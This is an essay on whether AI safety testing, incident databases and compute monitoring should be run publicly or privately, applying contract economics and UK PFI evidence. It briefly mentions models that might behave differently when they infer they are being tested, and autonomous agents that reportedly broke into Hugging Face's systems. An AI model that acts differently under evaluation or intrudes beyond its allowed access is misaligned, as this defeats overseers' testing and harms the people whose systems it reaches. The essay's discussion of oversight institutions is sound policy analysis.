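# Should AI safety evaluation and monitoring be publicly or privately provided?

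## What is being provided, and what makes it public or private?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, and a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. Outsiders depend on a small set of institutions to learn whether these models are dangerous. Some test models, some collect reports of accidents and misuse, and some try to track the computing power used in training. A few are government offices, and others are non-profits or businesses. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) describes governments as deciding whether to test advanced AI themselves, support a market of private auditors, or do both, and they are still deciding at the end of 2026.

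Governments have long had to decide whether to build hospitals, run prisons and inspect factories with their own staff or pay others to do it. Economic theory and considerable experience with those decisions can inform the similar choice about AI safety evaluation and monitoring. Using that evidence requires being clear about what is being provided and what "public" and "private" mean, since people use the two words in several senses.

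### Three kinds of infrastructure

An evaluation laboratory tests a model and produces findings about what it can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it behaves. This requires specialists, computing power, and tests that somebody has to build. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether models could break into a reasonably well-defended target without human help. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weak route in. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models got in on every completed run, and a third, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of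 about $168 per success.

The testers got those numbers after switching off the models' cyber safeguards. No security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than intended. A reader who saw only the 12 out of 12 would get the wrong idea of what the public version can do to a real company, so these conditions are as much a part of the laboratory's output as the score.

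An incident database turns reports of things that have gone wrong into records that people can search and compare. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, manages the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors process these submissions. An editor first checks whether the event is already on file, since five newspaper articles about one crash count as five reports of one incident. The editor then asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If it would not, the editor records a short neutral description, the date, and who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. The database also includes some cases of near harm, such as a robot behaving dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually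 not a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down.

VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025) reports that the database held more than 1,200 incidents by November 2025. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They work from public sources, so an accident known only to the company concerned will not appear. Other collections may count different events as incidents, because the field had no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025 (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025).

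Compute monitoring means tracking who holds and uses large amounts of AI computing power, to work out who could be training a very large model, and where. It can draw on records of chip sales, cloud companies' customer lists, reports from data centres, or signals from the hardware itself. The executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, for example, relied on companies' own reports. It told them to notify the US government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and to report the location and total power of any very large computing cluster they acquired. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

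### Six choices inside one question

Asking whether any of these should be public or private runs together six separate decisions:

1. Who sets the standard?
2. Who pays?
3. Who owns and operates the thing?
4. Who can compel access to what needs checking?
5. Who sees the results?
6. Who can act on them?

The audit of a large company's accounts in the UK combines public and private provision. Parliament requires the accounts, and a public regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, issues the rules that auditors follow. The company pays a private accounting firm, which does the checking with its own staff. Company law gives that firm the right to see the books and question employees, and makes it an offence to knowingly mislead the auditor, so a private business exercises a power granted by the state. The auditor's opinion goes to the shareholders and onto a public register. The auditor can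 refuse to approve the accounts or resign, but only shareholders can vote the directors out, and only regulators and courts can punish anyone.

Private accountants do the work in this arrangement, but the label "private" leaves out most of what makes it function. The AI examples mix public and private elements just as much.

| Choice | Zero Energy test | AI Incident Database | US reporting order, 2023–2025 |
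|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | UK AISI for the test, OpenAI for the danger threshold | The database's editors | Federal government |
| Pays | UK taxpayers | Donors and volunteers | Companies for reporting, taxpayers for collecting |
| Owns and operates | Government department | Private non-profit | US Commerce Department |
| Can compel access | Nobody | Nobody | Federal government |
| Sees the results | Anyone, once published | Anyone | Federal officials |
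| Can act on them | OpenAI, which decides on release | Nobody, through the database itself | Nobody, under the order itself |

OpenAI rates its own models on a scale that it wrote, and it had placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the top tier for cyber risk, "Critical". Thesis9 recounts that UK AISI, a government laboratory, reported that its results supported that rating. The government therefore supplied evidence on whether a model met a threshold that its developer had set.

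Government ownership does not guarantee an evaluator access to models. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. Private testers have the same difficulty, since they need both access to the models and the developers' permission to test them, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes of outside evaluators.

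Access also varies in depth. Testers may have only the access an ordinary customer has, or they may be able to examine a model's inner workings and the company's internal documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports agreement among researchers that deeper access allows closer scrutiny and that secure facilities can provide it with little loss of security, though developers and auditors have so far built less of this infrastructure than they could.

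### Why a market may supply too little

Economists call a good rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the owner can keep out people who do not pay. A sandwich is both, while a public good is neither, whether or not a government provides it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. They argue that AI safety work is also a public good, since the developer who pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Each developer then has a reason to free-ride by waiting for somebody else to pay.

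A published benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks for comparing models, fits the definition of a public good well. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists the costs of making one as experts' time, validation, computing infrastructure, and checks that the answers have not leaked into the models' training data. The maker pays all of these costs, while researchers, regulators, corporate buyers and the general public share the benefit. The paper uses α, a number below 1, for the fraction of the benefit that the maker can capture.

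If a test costs C to build and is worth V to society as a whole, it is worth building whenever V is greater than C. A for-profit maker builds it only when its share of that value, αV, is greater than C. If α were, say, one tenth, for-profit makers would not build any test worth between one and ten times its cost. *The Benchmark Ceiling* adds that the problem grows as models improve, because the stakes rise and the tests need constant renewal.

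Not everything a laboratory produces is a public good. A developer can commission a test and keep the report private, which makes the report excludable, and companies buy a great deal of testing for their own purposes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections that put the world market for AI assurance as high as $276 billion by 2030. But buyers probably pay for the tests that serve them. A bank will pay to learn whether a chatbot gives its customers correct answers, but it has much less reason to pay to learn whether the same model could help a stranger attack a hospital.

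The hospital in that example would suffer an externality, which is a harm (or, in other cases, a benefit) to people outside the deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that generates intimate images of people without their consent, where much of the harm falls on the victims rather than the developer. Companies have least reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer who delays a release to run more tests may also lose customers to a less careful rival.

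A developer also gains from a favourable result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes companies pursuing capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. Hiring an outside evaluator helps only partly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when the developers they judge are also their customers. Most buyers also cannot tell when a test is flattering. Dave and colleagues liken the capabilities behind a benchmark score to a credence good, one whose quality the customer cannot readily judge (car repair is a standard example).

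These incentives push in one direction, but they don't determine every case. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed, and that developers have credited outside reviewers with improving their internal tests. Some private effort is not for sale. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that thousands of people are willing to examine models for risks if companies will let them.

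An argument for public provision has to show that the government would do better than the market, not only that the market supplies too little. One obstacle is capture, in which an overseer's judgement bends towards the interests of those it oversees, or of politicians who control it. Even without a bribe, a private auditor may soften a finding to keep a client. A public laboratory that depends on a developer's goodwill has a similar reason to soften its findings, and the minister responsible for it may be courting the same developer for investment. These are possibilities rather than findings about any existing body.

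Public funding doesn't require public operation. If a test is a public good, that is a fairly direct reason for taxpayers to help pay for it, but it doesn't settle who should employ the testers. The UK already uses public money to support both private and public work. An £11 million government fund supports new assurance technologies, and UK AISI wrote Inspect, free testing software that independent evaluators and other countries' institutes use. Public operation can also be privately funded, if a government runs the laboratory itself and charges developers a compulsory fee.

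### How a Private Finance Initiative deal works

The largest British experiment in separating payment from operation was the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), under which private companies financed, built and maintained public assets, mostly schools, hospitals and other buildings. It got its name in 1992 and closed to new deals in 2018. The PFI is one form of public-private partnership (PPP), a long-term contract under which a private party builds or runs something for the public and carries part of the risk.

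Suppose a health authority wants a hospital that will cost £100 million to build. In ordinary procurement, the Treasury raises the money through taxes and borrowing, and private contractors build the hospital. In a PFI deal, the authority instead signs a contract with a special purpose company, which investors create for this one project. Its owners usually include the main building contractor and a services firm, and often a bank, according to the Institute for Government's *Private finance models for infrastructure*. Using the proportions in the National Audit Office's *PFI and PF2* (2018), the company would borrow about £90 million from banks or bondholders, and its owners would put in the remaining £10 million or so as equity. The company then hires firms to build the hospital and look after it.

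Once the hospital is ready for use, the authority pays an annual "unitary charge" for the rest of the contract, usually 25 to 30 years. The charge covers the debt and interest, the shareholders' dividends, the upkeep of the building, and in some deals services such as cleaning. The contract fixes the payments at the outset and links some or all of them to inflation. If the company lets standards slip, it loses part of its payment until they recover. When the contract ends, the building returns to the public sector.

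The contract also divides the risks. If construction runs over budget, the company generally bears the cost. If fewer patients come than planners expected, the authority still pays. Giving construction and upkeep to the same party is economically attractive because a company that must maintain a roof for 30 years has a reason to build a good one. Whether that made projects cheaper or better has to be judged from the programme's record. The National Audit Office counted more than 700 deals in operation, with a capital value of around £60 billion.

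Although a school is not much like a cyber test, PFI is relevant because hundreds of public bodies had to use a written contract to get a public service from a private owner, as a government buying AI evaluations would. Lux, Steinki and Ivanov (2026), in *Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure*, argue that such deals work when the government can specify, measure and enforce quality, since the private partner will aim at whatever the contract measures. Inspectors can check a road surface, but clinical outcomes are much harder to measure. Lux and colleagues find that partnerships for hospital buildings have done reasonably well in several countries, while those that extend to medical care have a more uneven record.

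Only some aspects of an AI evaluation's quality can be written into a contract. The contract can specify the number of test runs and the delivery date, but it can hardly specify how hard the testers should look for a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of yet.

A hospital serves for decades, but an AI safety test can become out of date as soon as it is used. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI meant it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. A 25-year contract to supply that test would have been out of date within a year.

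## When does economic theory favour government ownership?

Governments regularly sign what economists call incomplete contracts, which cannot list everything the government will want. When a question comes up that the contract does not settle, the power to decide it usually belongs to whoever owns the prison, hospital or laboratory concerned. Economists call this power residual control rights.

*Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (Hart, 2003) explains that ownership matters because real contracts don't cover every contingency. If a government could write one that did, it could get the same behaviour from a private prison company as from its own staff, and it would make no difference who owned the prison.

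Much of a service's quality is non-contractible, meaning that a contract cannot protect it because the buyer and the provider may both know that the service has got worse without being able to prove it to a court. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of an immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, which the company ESMOR ran for the US government. The contract specified what types of workers ESMOR should hire, but the company could comply while hiring guards whose previous job was watching over warehouse goods. It did break the contract's terms on training. When a riot started in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

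### A model of who should own the prison

Hart and colleagues turned this problem into a small mathematical model. One manager runs one facility, say a prison, for one government, and a contract sets out a basic service and its price. Beyond that, the manager can put effort into finding ways to cut costs, which also lowers quality, or into finding ways to raise quality. Call the first kind of effort e and the second i. The benefit to society, B, and the cost of running the prison, C, are then:

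B = B0 − b(e) + β(i)

C = C0 − c(e)

The basic service has benefit B0 and cost C0. The manager puts effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality, at a personal cost of e + i. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e), as when a prison hires fewer or cheaper guards. Work on quality adds β(i), net of the cost of implementing the improvement. Both sides can see all of this but a court cannot verify it, and neither kind of change breaches the contract. If a change needs both sides' agreement, they bargain over it and split the gain equally.

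A prime mark (′) stands for the effect of one extra unit of effort. The best outcome for society requires:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

The manager should keep cutting costs and improving quality until another pound's worth of effort on either yields only a pound of benefit, after subtracting the damage done by cost cutting.

Under private ownership, the manager is a contractor who owns the prison, and the conditions change to:

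c′(e) = 1 and β′(i)/2 = 1

The contractor can cut costs without asking anybody and keeps the whole saving. The damage, b′, drops out of the first condition because it falls on other people, so the contractor cuts too much. The government owes nothing for a quality improvement that the contract does not mention, so the contractor has to negotiate a new price and gets only half the gain. The contractor therefore puts too little effort into quality.

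Under public ownership, the manager is an employee:

(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

A public manager needs the government's permission for any change, so the two sides bargain over the saving minus the damage, and the condition includes b′ again. But the manager gets at most half of any gain, and the share is smaller when λ, which measures from 0 to 1 how hard the manager is to replace, is lower. At λ = 1, nobody else could put the manager's ideas into practice, while at λ = 0.4 the government could bring in somebody new and still get 60% of the ideas' value. Public managers therefore make too little effort of both kinds, but they have no reason to save money by doing hidden damage.

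### Putting numbers into the model

Suppose all amounts are in millions of pounds, and c(e) = 4√e, b(e) = ke and β(i) = 4√i. The number k sets how much harm cost-cutting does. These functions keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real prison.

The private contractor cuts costs until e = 4, which saves £8 million for £4 million of effort. If k = 1, the cuts also do £4 million of damage, so society makes no net gain from them. The contractor also puts £1 million of effort into quality, which adds £4 million of benefit, so the surplus above B0 − C0 is £3 million. An irreplaceable public manager puts the same effort into quality but far less into cost-cutting, and the surplus is about £4.8 million.

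| | Quality effort i | Cost-cutting effort e, k = 1 | Surplus, k = 1 | Cost-cutting effort e, k = 0.25 | Surplus, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 4 | 1 | 6.0 | 2.56 | 7.2 |
| Private ownership | 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Public ownership, λ = 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 4.8 | 0.79 | 5.6 |
| Public ownership, λ = 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 2.6 | 0.15 | 2.8 |

With k = 1, public ownership does better as long as the manager is fairly hard to replace. It falls behind once λ drops below about 0.49, because by then the manager has little reason to try anything. With k = 0.25, private ownership does better even if the public manager is irreplaceable. (For such a manager, the two arrangements are level when k is about 0.41.)

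Hart and colleagues prove this more generally. Private ownership is better if cost-cutting does little damage to quality, or if there is little scope for cost-cutting and public employees have weak incentives. Government ownership is clearly better only if the damage cancels most of the savings and either quality improvements are unimportant or public employees have nearly as much reason to make them as a contractor would. In the model, costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower.

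The model favours private rubbish collection, because careless collection does little lasting harm. It also favours private weapons makers, because a government can test a weapon against written requirements and innovation matters a great deal. It favours public prisons, especially maximum-security ones, because contracts are vague about when guards may use force. It also favours keeping foreign policy in government hands, because a government that had contracted it out would have to renegotiate, and probably pay, whenever it changed its policy towards another country. Schools and hospitals are harder to place, because cost-cutting can do great damage there but innovation is also very valuable.

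### Competition, corruption and patronage

The basic model leaves out competition. If users could choose among private suppliers and judge quality, a supplier that let quality slip would lose money, and private supply would be best. Hart and colleagues think this makes a strong case for private schools that compete for government vouchers. They see a weaker case for private hospitals, since patients often can't tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. Competition for a single government's business strengthens the case for private firms less, because a government can also switch between public managers.

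It also matters who chooses the provider. Hart and colleagues consider letting convicts choose their own prison but reject the idea because prisons might compete for them by allowing gangs, drugs and even easy escapes. An AI developer that picks its own evaluator has a similar but weaker interest in choosing a lenient one.

The model also starts by assuming that the government is honest. If a politician takes bribes, a company will pay well to own the prison, since it can expect half of the surplus from the contract that follows. A would-be public governor will pay nothing for the job, because the department could replace them before they started. Corruption therefore leads to too much privatisation. Patronage has the opposite effect, because politicians can more easily give jobs to their supporters, or above-market wages to a powerful union, when the government runs the service.

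### Evidence for the trade-off

Shleifer soon became more sceptical of public ownership. *State Versus Private Ownership* (Shleifer 1998) argued that governments can address many worries about private firms through contracts and regulation, without owning anything. By contrast, *Is public ownership or privatisation better* (2025) rejects the idea that private contractors invariably cut costs and innovate more than public employees, and calls the claims behind it "evidence-free". This criticism is partly justified for the 1997 paper, which derives those advantages from assumptions about bargaining, and whose authors admit that systematic evidence on prison quality did not exist.

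*The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) provides better, more recent evidence from ambulances in Stockholm, where private companies on five-year contracts work alongside a public provider. Dispatchers generally send the nearest ambulance, whoever owns it, and patients cannot choose. The study compares people who called from the same small block of the city, so chance largely decided whether a public or private ambulance came.

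The contracts measured response times and threatened fines for slow departures, but they did not cover deaths. Private crews reached patients 7% faster, but their patients were 1.4% more likely to die within three years, which comes to about 420 additional deaths for each year of service. Private crews also left 32% more patients at home. The likely reason is staffing, since the private companies used longer hours and more temporary workers and gave less training. These results are very close to what the model predicts. Private provision also saved money, but Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that the lost healthy life years were worth considerably more.

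Private provision doesn't have the same effect in every service. In *Privatization and Quality*, Bergman, Johansson and colleagues (2014) examined how opening Swedish elderly care to private providers affected death rates. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite this line of research as finding lower mortality in private nursing homes than in public ones. They suggest that choice could explain why these results differ from those for ambulances, since ambulance patients can't choose their provider.

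*The Limits of Government Outsourcing* (Duflo, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Chennai, India, that is harder to fit into the model. The city government randomly assigned neighbourhoods to have their property taxes reassessed by private firms or by its own inspectors. Under the model, the private firms should have done well because tax revenue is easy to measure, but the government inspectors brought in 87% more additional revenue per property. The inspectors also checked more properties in about half the working days, and their measurements were more accurate. Paying some of the firms a share of the extra tax made no significant difference.

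Duflo and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is procurement. The city set every firm's price at the lowest bid, then tried to bargain it down further. Only three of the more than 20 interested firms accepted the terms, and they hired assessors with an average of 1.4 years' experience, compared with 11 for the government's inspectors. The second is authority. Owners refused entry to private assessors more often, even though the assessors carried official letters, and government inspectors returned after a refusal almost four times as often as private assessors did.

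As in the Chennai case, an AI evaluator needs access to something its owner may prefer to keep closed. But the Chennai inspectors' advantage came from their power to use the state's authority, so a government evaluator with no legal right to see a model, such as UK AISI, would not automatically have that advantage.

### Should one company build the asset and run it?

Hart later applied the same reasoning to public-private partnerships, where private companies do the work in any case. The government can sign one contract with a company that builds and runs the prison, as in a PFI deal, or separate contracts for the two jobs.

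The builder can again invest in two ways. One is good for everybody, such as making the building airier, more pleasant and easier to run. The other lowers running costs but also quality, such as installing an electric fence so that the prison needs fewer guards. Spending i on the good investment saves γ(i) in running costs and gives the public a benefit of β(i). It would be best for society if the builder increased i until β′(i) + γ′(i) = 1 and made none of the harmful investment.

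A builder who will not run the prison gains from neither investment, so i = e = 0 and the government gets the cheapest building the contract allows. A builder who will also run the prison invests until γ′(i) = 1 and c′(e) = 1. The building improves, but by less than it should, because the builder still ignores β. The builder now also saves money by lowering the quality of the service.

Hart concludes that partnerships suit cases where the government can easily specify the service but not the asset. Hart tentatively suggests partnerships for hospitals, and separate contracts for the asset and the service for prisons and schools. Hart also finds it strange that policymakers defend partnerships as a source of cheap finance, since it is hard to imagine a better borrower than a government that can raise taxes.

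For a cyber evaluation, the asset is a simulated network such as Zero Energy, and the service is testing each new model on it and interpreting the results. A company that did both would have a reason to build a reliable network. It would also have a reason to build one that needs little skilled attention, but skilled attention is probably what reveals dangers that nobody planned for. If the service is meant to include looking for such dangers, the service is the part that is hard to specify, which counts against bundling.

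### Owners who care about the result

The contractor in the 1997 model cares only about money, but some private organisations care about the work itself. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, ask who should own a public good when both the government and a private organisation value it. In their example, only the government knows how to improve a school. The improvement costs the government 2 and is worth 1 to the government and 5 to an educational charity, which has money but cannot make the improvement.

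If the government owns the school, it won't make the improvement. Once the work was under way, the government would finish it even if the charity contributed nothing, so the charity would have no reason to contribute. The charity would get its benefit of 5 for free, and the government would have spent 2 for a benefit of 1. If the charity owns the school, it needs the government's continued help to get any benefit. The two then bargain over a total benefit of 6 and take 3 each. This leaves the government with a net gain of 1, so it makes the improvement.

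In this model, the party that values the good most should be the owner, even if the other party has all the expertise. This result depends on both parties valuing the good. A company that cares only about payment should be the owner only if its contribution matters much more than the government's. The rule can also fail when the parties want different things from the same project, a difference Besley and Ghatak call "ideology". For example, a charity worried about human extinction and a government worried about foreign spies might both value AI testing highly but disagree about what to test.

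In the earlier prison example, a private contractor that cared about quality would also cut costs less. If k = 1 and the contractor counted half of any damage as its own loss, it would stop cutting costs at e = 1.8 instead of 4. Even with no extra effort on quality, the surplus would rise from £3 million to about £4.8 million, the same as under the best public manager.

A buyer may not be able to tell which providers care about quality, but legal status can help. A non-profit cannot pay its profits out to the people who control it. Those people can only spend the money inside the organisation, for example on nicer offices or shorter hours. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, assume that the founder values a pound spent this way at less than a pound of cash. Suppose the founder values it at 50p. Saving a pound by lowering quality is then worth half as much to the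 founder as to a for-profit owner, while the harm to reputation or conscience is the same. The founder therefore keeps raising quality until the next improvement costs twice as much as a for-profit rival would be willing to spend on it.

This works even if the founders are entirely selfish, but not if they can later turn the organisation into an ordinary company and take the money. Glaeser and Shleifer give diamond certification as an example. Buyers rely on the Gemological Institute of America to grade stones, and it is a non-profit, presumably so that they will trust it not to favour sellers. An AI evaluator whose customers are developers has much the same problem. Non-profit status would weaken its financial reason to please them, although it would still need their fees to pay salaries.

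### What an evaluation contract can specify

Besides test runs and deadlines, a contract for AI testing can specify working hours and the testers' resources. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how three inputs affect an audit: how far the auditor can see into the model, how many queries the auditor may make, and how much computing power the auditing method uses. More queries and computing power helped most in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had tampered with the model's reported answers. A government could write any of these inputs into a contract and check that it got them.

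Readers of a safety report may be unable to tell how much effort went into looking for unforeseen dangers. Two laboratories could test the same model and issue identical reports saying they found no dangerous ability, even though the first used a procedure with a 90% chance of detecting the ability if it was present and the second used one with a 10% chance. Suppose neither procedure gives false alarms. A reader who knew these detection rates and initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the ability should lower that estimate to about 9% after reading only the first report, but to about 47% after reading only the second.

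*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states that a "nothing found" result is only as informative as the procedure's ability to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Differences in effort can also be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a non-profit evaluator, on tasks that models carry out as agents, where the results depended much more on how well the testers drew out a model's abilities than on which version of the model they tested. There is also no standard of thoroughness that a contract could simply require. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that the tests of the time could not rule out a given harmful capability.

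A buyer can make some of this effort contractible. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability being tested. A government could include such a model among those it sends for evaluation, without telling the laboratory, and pay only if the laboratory detected the ability. But this works only for dangers that somebody has already identified, and the test overstates the laboratory's skill if the real model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested.

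Hidden cost-cutting could badly damage an evaluation, but new and better tests are also very valuable because the old ones become outdated so quickly. In the model, that combination makes evaluation more like a school or a hospital than a prison, and the model does not clearly support either public or private ownership of schools and hospitals. The case for public ownership is stronger for open-ended searches than for routine tests that a buyer can check.

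The value of λ is also uncertain. Good testers of frontier models are scarce, so a public laboratory could not easily replace its best people, which should give them more bargaining power and better incentives. But λ only describes people who have already taken the job, and the 1997 model leaves out the possibility that a public laboratory cannot recruit the right people. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that governments face structural limits in this field because the systems change quickly and the work takes deep specialist knowledge.

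### Where the assumptions fit AI badly

Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from cutting costs never exceeds the savings. This is plausible for prison food, but skipping a safety test could save a few thousand pounds and cause far more than that in damage. Allowing for such cases would strengthen the argument against using a contractor who is free to reduce quality to save money.

They also assume that the buyer can see how much effort the provider makes, but a department reading a "nothing found" report may not be able to. This weakens one of the main arguments for private ownership, because a contractor can hardly negotiate a higher price for thoroughness that the buyer can't see. Public laboratories have the same problem if their managers are not specialists.

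AI evaluators can work for several governments and for developers, whereas the prison's only possible customer is the government. Extra customers could help pay for expensive tests and would make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, but developers who pay for tests bring the conflict of interest described earlier. The contractor in the model damages quality only to save money. An evaluator that also hopes for repeat business has another reason to skimp, which moves its effort even further from what society would want.

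The assumption that the government is honest is also doubtful, and not only because of bribes and jobs. A government rarely objects to an accurate count of the prisoners in its prisons, but one that has staked its economic plans on AI, or uses a model in its armed forces, may care a great deal about what an evaluator finds. Government ownership would then give residual control over the testing to a party with an interest in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly argues that most auditing should be left to private bodies under public supervision, so that no single institution holds all the power over AI oversight.

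Finally, the prison model gives control of the facility to either the government or the contractor. In an AI evaluation, the most important asset is usually the AI model, which belongs to neither. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices carrying out the only external investigation. They had agreed in advance to seven questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI kept control of everything the agreement left open, and would have done so even if the researchers had been civil servants working on the same terms.

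## Did private finance make public projects cheaper or better?

Hart found it strange that policymakers defended partnerships as a source of cheap finance, and the PFI's record supports that doubt. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits UK government spending for Parliament, reported in 2018 that investors in deals signed since 2013 expected to earn 2 to 4 percentage points more than the government paid to borrow. In four social housing deals from 2013, when credit was scarce, they expected more than 8%, over 5 points above the government's rate. Private finance could therefore save money only if the companies built or ran projects well enough to make up for the higher cost of finance.

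### What the deals cost

Public bodies paid £10.3 billion on their 700 or so deals in 2016–17 and owed another £199 billion, with payments running into the 2040s. The charges cover decades of upkeep and services as well as the assets themselves, so the gap between £199 billion and the deals' capital value of £60 billion is not all mark-up. As contracts have run down, the amount owed has fallen to £136 billion on 665 contracts in March 2024, according to *Government's use of private finance for infrastructure* (2025) by the Committee of Public Accounts, the MPs who examine public spending.

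A fairer comparison prices the same buildings under private and public finance. The Department for Education did this for a group of schools built under PF2, a revised version of PFI introduced in 2012. The NAO used the department's figures to calculate that the schools would cost about 40% more in cash over the life of the contract than if the government had borrowed the money itself at 2.5%. In 2011 the Treasury Committee, another committee of MPs, put the extra cost of a privately financed hospital at 70%.

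Both numbers are forecasts for particular cases, so neither is an average for the whole programme. They also exclude the value of passing risks, such as construction overruns, to the company. That protection is worth something, but it is hard to believe it was worth 40% in this case, because schools are among the least risky things to build.

Interest explains much of the gap, but the structure of the deals added other costs. A PFI company has to insure its building, whereas the government normally carries its own risks without buying insurance. Lenders charged arrangement fees of 1% to 2%, and running the company took another 1% to 2% of the payments. The NAO estimated that the companies together held more than £4 billion in cash reserves to satisfy their lenders. Because the companies had to set prices decades ahead, they set them cautiously. The Department of Health found in 2012 that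 bidders were pricing insurance 20% above the market rate in case it became more expensive.

### What the public got for the money

The best evidence in PFI's favour concerns construction budgets. Project managers told the NAO that PFI projects came in on budget more often than others, and five of the eight government departments that answered a 2017 survey question thought PFI made construction costs more certain. But the Treasury Committee found that some companies charged more for construction to cover problems that might never arise. The Department for Education compared similar schools in one building programme and found that the method of finance made little or no difference to construction costs.

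PFI also protected maintenance. The contracts required companies to keep buildings up to a set standard, so PFI hospitals spent more on maintenance. Other hospitals could put off repairs, and many did. Between 2014–15 and 2015–16, health trusts' reported backlog of critical repairs grew by more than half, to £2.3 billion. In 2015–16 and 2016–17, the Treasury let the NHS move more than £1 billion from its investment budget into day-to-day spending.

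When defects appeared, the companies had to fix them, which was better for taxpayers than paying for the repairs. The NAO cites faults in PFI schools in Edinburgh and fire safety problems in PFI hospitals, which the companies were fixing at the time. But these defects count against the theory that a company that has to maintain a building for 30 years will build it properly in the first place. Higher maintenance spending didn't guarantee good condition either. The Committee of Public Accounts heard that PFI schools in Stoke-on-Trent had fallen into an unacceptable state, and that officials had to negotiate a £30 million improvement fund with the private partner.

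Day-to-day services did not get cheaper. The NAO's samples showed similar costs in PFI and non-PFI hospitals. Later figures from London showed that cleaning and similar services cost more under PFI, although the Department of Health and Social Care objected that the contracts might require different standards of cleaning. Of the four departments that could answer the NAO's question about running costs, three said these costs were higher under PFI and one said they were the same. Officials usually left cleaning and catering out of the later PF2 contracts.

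These surveys are small and record what officials believed. International evidence is also mixed. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found no evidence that private finance produced better infrastructure in advanced economies, but did find that partnerships usually finished on time and on budget.

A PFI project could finish on budget and still cost more than the public body first expected, because prices could rise until the two sides agreed final terms. The NAO found that the capital costs of PFI housing had increased significantly from the initial estimates. The public sector also still carried some risk after the contract was signed. The Committee of Public Accounts noted that the government had to complete two hospital projects after the construction company Carillion went into liquidation in 2018.

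### Nobody measured the results

The UK could have settled much of this by recording what each project cost and how well it worked, but the Treasury never collected those results. Companies and departments forecast the benefits when they signed a deal, but nobody later checked the forecasts. In 2018 the National Audit Office said it still could not find a sound evaluation of how private finance had performed, either for single projects or for the whole programme.

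The Committee of Public Accounts asked the government that year to publish data on PFI's benefits. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which then oversaw major projects, tried to evaluate those benefits but reported in 2021 that it could draw no meaningful conclusions. The Treasury said there were no data on what the private companies had done or on what a public version of the same project would have achieved.

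Officials told the NAO that they had not measured the benefits of publicly financed buildings either, and in 2025 the Treasury admitted that 37% of all major government projects had no evaluation plan. So the lack of proof that PFI worked doesn't show that ordinary procurement would have done better. It does mean that the government signed PFI contracts for 26 years without learning which ones were worthwhile.

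### Why public bodies chose it anyway

Most PFI debt did not count as government debt in the national accounts, the figures that ministers use for their borrowing targets. A government could therefore open a hospital without appearing to borrow for it. Most of the debt did appear in departments' own accounts, but politicians and the press focused more on the national figures. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, called this a "fiscal illusion".

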